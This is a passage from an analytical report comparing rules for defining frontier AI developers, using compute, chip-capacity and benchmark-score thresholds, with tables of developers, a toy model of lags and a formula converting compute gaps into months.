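The estimates cover chips used for research, training and answering users. Epoch AI converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated 8-bit speed. The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's documentation, in thousands.

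| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,740 | 1,250–2,190 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,580 | 1,010–2,550 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,720 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,640 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 635 | 587–787 |

At a threshold of one million H100-equivalents, none of the five would have qualified at the end of 2024. A year later, three would have, and Meta would have missed by 0.4%, a gap far smaller than the width of its interval. Allowing for the intervals, the 2025 count could be from two to four. The capacity of all five at least tripled during the year, so a fixed threshold on chips would go out of date about as fast as one on training compute.

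### What a company's resources can reveal

Meta's case is the strongest argument for considering resources. A one-year window would have excluded Meta for the seven months before it released Muse Spark in April 2026. At the end of 2025, its AI laboratory had about 84% as much computing capacity as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. A rule that included any developer with at least half of OpenAI's capacity would have counted Meta throughout.

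A company with enough chips can try again to train a frontier model, but the attempt may fail. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and never released it.

Spending and chip use also include work on unreleased models, which public benchmarks miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on financial markets. Such a company could still exceed a research spending threshold. SB 53 can also cover unreleased models, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run.

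### Rented chips, parent companies and efficient developers

A rule based on who owns the chips would give a very different list from one based on who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so they would not qualify under an ownership rule, while the cloud companies that supply them could. The rule would also credit SpaceXAI with chips that Anthropic uses. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites in mid-2026, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after Anthropic's share.

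Counting chips by who uses them is better, but it still requires deciding whether to include chips that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change estimates of the two developers' computing capacity by around 10–25%. It includes these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but probably not for OpenAI, which did not pay for them.

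When a laboratory is part of a larger company, its frontier AI work is hard to separate from the company's other activities. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents owned by Google at the end of 2025 and estimates that 69% were installed and running. It then assigns 46% of those to Google DeepMind, which gives 1.58 million. The 46% is partly guesswork and could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Meta's frontier AI computing is also hard to separate because the company uses huge numbers of chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

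The most serious problem with thresholds based on company resources is that they can omit efficient developers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost nine points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-4.5, which was released nine months earlier, with about 1% of GPT-4.5's estimated training compute. Epoch AI's chip study has no figures for DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer, so it can't show which of them would meet a given threshold. If DeepSeek's total research budget is below $1 billion, the Carnegie wording would exclude it no matter how good its next model is.

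## The same developers counted under every rule

On 28 May 2026, each of the twelve developers in the table below met at least one of seven rules, but only OpenAI is known to have met all seven. The number of developers known to qualify under each rule ranges from two to ten.

The compute figures come from Epoch AI's table of that date, or from its mid-2025 list for models not in the table. The scores are from September 2026, after Epoch AI refitted the index to newer data. The refitted index includes scores for several models that were already out in May but had no score then, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. "Unknown" means that the model that would decide whether a developer counts has no current figure and could plausibly fall on either side.

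| Developer | Ever above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 in the past year | Ever above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Within 10 index points | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
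| Meta | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Unknown | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Unknown | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inflection | Yes | No | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
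| NVIDIA | Yes | Unknown | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Known to qualify** | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| **Unknown** | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many of the unknowns are easy to guess. Google and Anthropic almost certainly trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in the past year, but none of their models from that period has a published estimate. Anthropic would meet both stricter compute rules if we used the 2025 list's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, but the newer table gives no figure for it. Anthropic also released that model on 22 May 2025, a week too early to count as a model from the past year. Inflection almost certainly fails all three score rules, because its latest listed model dates from March 2024.

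A few of the other entries are judgement calls. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer needs 5.0 × 10^25 to be within a factor of ten. The largest published figures for Google and Meta are 5.0 and 5.2 × 10^25, almost exactly on that line. Google's figure is for a model from 2023 and Meta's is for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, so neither figure settles whether the developer qualifies. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai get a "No" for the two higher compute lines because none of their models from the past year that have a compute estimate used more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. NVIDIA gets a "No" for scores because even Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it released a week after the cut-off date, scored four points too low for the 12-month window.

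Including developers outside the table would change some of the totals. ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco would bring the number of developers ever above 10^25 FLOP to 13. MiniMax misses the 12-month window by 0.28 points.

### Two rankings behind seven columns

The three score columns apply different cutoffs to the same ranking. On 28 May, a developer needed 153.06 points to be within six months of the leader, 151.71 to be within 10 points, and 147.06 to be within 12 months. Any developer that met a stricter rule therefore also met the looser ones, and the counts rise from four to six to nine. The compute columns also apply different cutoffs to a single ranking, except that one of them leaves out older models.

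Some disagreements in the table are therefore only about where to set the cut-off. Meta and Moonshot are 1.6 points apart, and the 10-point cut-off happens to fall between them. Other disagreements are about what to measure. Mistral is above 10^25 FLOP but outside every score window, while DeepSeek is below 10^25 FLOP but inside the 12-month window, so moving a cut-off can't settle which of them is closer to the frontier.

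OpenAI passes every rule, but it takes three models to do so. GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 is the one from the past year above 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5.5 Pro has the top score. Google and Anthropic pass every rule that outsiders can check. Meta and xAI fail only the six-month window, by 0.50 and 0.97 points. Alibaba passes five of the seven rules, but two of those depend on a speculative compute estimate for Qwen3-Max.

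### DeepSeek and xAI

DeepSeek's only "Yes" is for the 12-month window, and xAI's only "No" is for the six-month window. Their models make a useful comparison because they have had similar scores for more than a year but were trained with very different amounts of compute.

| DeepSeek model | Compute (FLOP) | ECI | xAI model | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 | Grok 3 (April 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
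| V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 146.9 |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.2 | Grok 4.20 (February 2026) | No figure | 152.1 |

R1 and Grok 3 are less than a point apart, although xAI used about 100 times as much compute. If the error labels on the two estimates are right and the errors are independent, the true compute ratio is probably between 8 and 1,300. DeepSeek released R1 first, so it can't have benefited from later methods. Extra training in reasoning helped R1, but even the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which used slightly less compute than R1, was only two points behind Grok 3.

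The ratio for V3.2 and Grok 4 is about 120, but this comparison is less reliable because DeepSeek had almost five more months to work with and the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

xAI also depends on different models for different columns. It meets the compute rules with Grok 4 and the score rules with Grok 4.20, whose compute nobody has published. Grok 4 alone would miss even the 12-month window, by 0.15 points. No single xAI model is known to be near the frontier on both measures.

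The largest published compute figures for the two companies differ by a factor of about 50, while their best models in May scored 2.9 points apart on the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, V4-Pro can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as those Grok 4.20 can handle.

DeepSeek falls within the 12-month window on more than one measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, two of them non-public, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the refitted ECI, V4-Pro was 8.5 months behind on the day of its release.

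DeepSeek was more optimistic, putting the lag at about 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI reports that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked about as capable as models two months old. Whether DeepSeek was within six months of the leader when it released the model therefore depends on the choice of tests, but all these estimates put it within twelve.

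The two companies' scores have since moved closer together. In August 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2.

### Five developers that never catch up

The number of developers above a fixed compute threshold can grow even when no developer is gaining on any other. Suppose five developers follow the same path, with constant lags of 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, and the leader's largest run grows fivefold a year. If the leader reaches 10^25 FLOP in month 0, the others reach it in months 6, 12, 18 and 24, so the count rises from one to five in two years.

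| Month | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Developers above 10^25 | Developers above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 18 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The number of developers within a factor of ten of the leader's compute stays at three over the two years, because the leader always has 2.2, 5, 11 and 25 times as much compute as the other four. The number above 10^25 FLOP rises from one to five in the same period, so someone who saw only that column would probably conclude that the frontier had become much more crowded.

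In month 24, five, two or three of the same five developers count as frontier developers, depending on the rule. The counts can differ even when the data contain no errors and the industry hasn't changed.

After month 24, the count above 10^25 FLOP stops growing because it already includes every developer in the model. The real industry has many more companies with longer lags, so a real count can keep rising for years. This drift is also part of why Kumar and Manning forecast so many models above 10^25 FLOP by 2028.

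As a compute threshold ages, it also becomes harder to count the models above it. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, and it warned in 2025 that for a threshold as low as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times higher. Counts at 10^25 FLOP will eventually have a similar problem.

The model is heavily simplified. For example, it assumes developers scale up smoothly, whereas real developers train a very large model every year or two, so their lags change abruptly. The simplified model still shows that a rising count of developers above a fixed threshold is weak evidence that they are catching up, because the count would rise even if they weren't.

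### Converting a compute gap into months

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose the leader's largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year. A developer that is *L* years behind has the compute the leader had *L* years ago, so the leader's compute is now *g*^*L* times as large. Setting this ratio equal to the factor *f* that a rule allows, and taking logarithms, gives

*L* = log(*f*) / log(*g*)

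With a factor of ten and fivefold growth, *L* is 1 / 0.699 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. In the model, that includes the developer 12 months behind and excludes the one 18 months behind.

The result depends on how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models grows fourfold to sixfold a year (90% range), so a tenfold difference equals 15 to 20 months of growth.

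| Annual growth in compute | Lag for a factor of 3.2 (months) | Lag for a factor of 10 (months) | Developers in the model within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12.6 | 25.2 | 5 |
| 4× | 10.0 | 19.9 | 4 |
| 5× | 8.6 | 17.2 | 3 |
| 6× | 7.7 | 15.4 | 3 |
| 10× | 6.0 | 12.0 | 3 |

A relative compute rule is not perfectly neutral either. If growth slowed from fivefold to threefold a year, the count in the model would rise from three to four after about three months and to five after about 21 months, even though every developer would still be as many months behind as before. The count would rise because the leader's recent growth would be smaller, which would narrow the gaps in compute.

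Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. It expected developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold increase would take nearly 22 months. But developers could respond by using more chips, and then growth might not slow at all.

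The formula works for anything that grows at a steady rate. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a rule that admitted any developer whose largest training run cost at least a tenth as much as the leader's would allow a lag of about 22 months.

Steady progress looks like a straight line on the index's scale, so dividing a gap in points by the rate of progress converts it to time. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 10 points is about 8.6 months of progress. This fits the main table, where the 10-point count lies between the six-month and 12-month counts.

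Compute doesn't fit nearly as well. A factor of ten in compute corresponds to 17 months, so it should admit more developers than a 12-month window. But in May 2026 it admitted at most five, while the 12-month window admitted nine. The difference is four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which had matched the best scores of a year earlier and, as far as anyone knows, used much less compute than the leaders.

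The formula assumes that the same compute gives a follower the same capability it gave the leader. DeepSeek and xAI show that this assumption can be badly wrong. By largest known training run, DeepSeek was about 29 months behind xAI, the leader. By score, DeepSeek was 9.7 months behind the first model to reach its score, and xAI was 6.3 months behind the first to reach its own. The formula is good for comparing cut-offs, but not for dating a particular company's capabilities.

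### The count at three dates

The next table applies several of the rules at the end of 2023, at the end of June 2025 and on 28 May 2026. It covers all developers with published figures, including those outside the main table.

| Rule | End of 2023 | End of June 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever above 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP in the past year | 3 | 9 | At least 3 |
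| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 5 | 2 known, probably up to 5 |
| Within 12 months of the leading score | 2–6 | 9 | 9 |
| Within 6 months of the leading score | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The 12-month count for 2023 is rough because the index has no score for the best model of December 2022, which was a version of GPT-3.5. Using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a stand-in gives six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese start-up 01.AI. That count leaves out Stability AI, whose model was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about five points higher, and using it instead leaves only OpenAI and Anthropic.

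The six-month count for 2023 is firmer. GPT-4 was the model to match, and no other developer with a scored model had matched it by the end of the year. This holds even with GPT-4's lower score from June 2023.

Between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, the number of developers counted rose under every rule, so the increase was not purely an effect of the fixed threshold. But the number ever above 10^25 FLOP rose by nine, while the numbers within a factor of ten and within six months of the frontier each rose by two.

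After mid-2025 the counts no longer even move in the same direction. The cumulative count rose by one because of the speculative estimate for Alibaba. The six-month count rose from three to four when Alibaba joined. The 12-month count stayed at nine, with Moonshot and Z.ai replacing Mistral and Microsoft. The two other compute counts fell, but mainly because estimates are missing.

### Separating the causes of a change

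A count of frontier developers can change because developers enter or leave the field, two companies merge, the cutoff moves, or someone revises the estimates. Only entry, exit and, in a different way, mergers change who is competing.

Mistral appears to have dropped out of the 12-month group because it fell further behind. The company was 7.8 months behind when it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. On the refitted index, Mistral Medium 3.5 was already more than 16 months behind when it came out in April 2026.

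A threshold based on the largest known training run can exclude a developer whose own models haven't changed. In November 2023, the largest known run was GPT-4, and at least five developers were within a factor of ten of it: OpenAI, Google, Inflection, Anthropic and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. In December, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger run, and Anthropic and the Institute no longer qualified, even though their largest models were still Claude 2 and Falcon-180B.

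With a time window, the qualifying score changes on predictable dates. GPT-5 left the 12-month window on 7 August 2026, a year after its release, which raised the score needed to 150. DeepSeek would no longer have qualified with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it had released a better model, an updated V4 Flash, one week earlier.

Revisions can be just as large. Epoch AI says that scores "may shift slightly" when it adds new data, even for models whose own results haven't changed. Between the May and September versions, Meta's Muse Spark lost 2.6 points and GPT-5.5 Pro gained 2.4, so Meta's gap to the leader grew from 4.2 points to 9.2. For the same day in May, the revised scores cut the six-month count from five to four, removing Meta and xAI and adding Alibaba. The 12-month count stayed at nine, but DeepSeek replaced MiniMax.

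The number of developers within a factor of ten appears to fall from five to two because some estimates were withdrawn and others are missing. The threshold rose only from 4.6 to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP after mid-2025, and all five developers would still qualify on the 2025 estimates, with Google exactly at the threshold.

The table separates these effects by changing one thing at a time. It shows how the number of developers within 10 points of the leader changes from the scores available in May 2026 to those available on 1 September.

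| Step | Developers affected | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May, with the scores available then | | 8 |
| 28 May, with the September scores | Moonshot and Z.ai leave | 6 |
| Add models released by 1 September, keeping the May line | Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek enter | 9 |
| Move the line up to match the new leader, Claude Fable 5 | Z.ai leaves | 8 |
| Combine any developers that merged | None | 8 |

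The count was eight at both the start and the end, so a chart of the published figures would show no change. Revisions removed two developers, new models added three and the higher line removed one. The order of these steps affects which developers are added or removed. If the line moves before the new models come in, xAI drops out and then returns with a better model, while Z.ai never enters. The higher line would still remove one developer and the new models would still add three.

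No merger affected these counts, since SpaceX was not a frontier developer when it bought xAI. In the five-developer model, a merger between the leader and the developer six months behind would reduce the number of developers within a factor of ten of the leader's compute from three to two. If the merged company also pooled its compute for a single run, that run would be about 1.45 times as large as the leader's previous one. The developer 12 months behind would then have about a seventh of the leader's compute instead of a fifth. It would still qualify, but a narrower rule might exclude it even though its own work had not changed.

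### Which counts can fall

The two cumulative compute counts can fall only through a revised estimate or a merger counted as one company.

Requiring a model from the past year lets the count fall when developers stop releasing large models, but the count hardly changes when a leader pulls away. Suppose all the lags in the five-developer model doubled after every developer had passed 10^25 FLOP. All five would stay in the count as long as they kept releasing large models, while the counts of developers within a factor of ten and within 12 months of the leader would both fall from three to two.

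If the two developers furthest behind shut down, the number of developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP released in the past year would fall from five to three within 12 months of their last releases. The counts within a factor of ten and within 12 months would stay at three, because neither company was ever in them.

The count under a 10-point rule can also fall, either because the leader improves faster than the others or because a developer stops releasing better models. Readers can see any of these falls only if new figures continue to be published. The past-year count above 10^25 FLOP went from nine in mid-2025 to at least three in May 2026. Because the main table has seven unknowns, the count may not have fallen at all.
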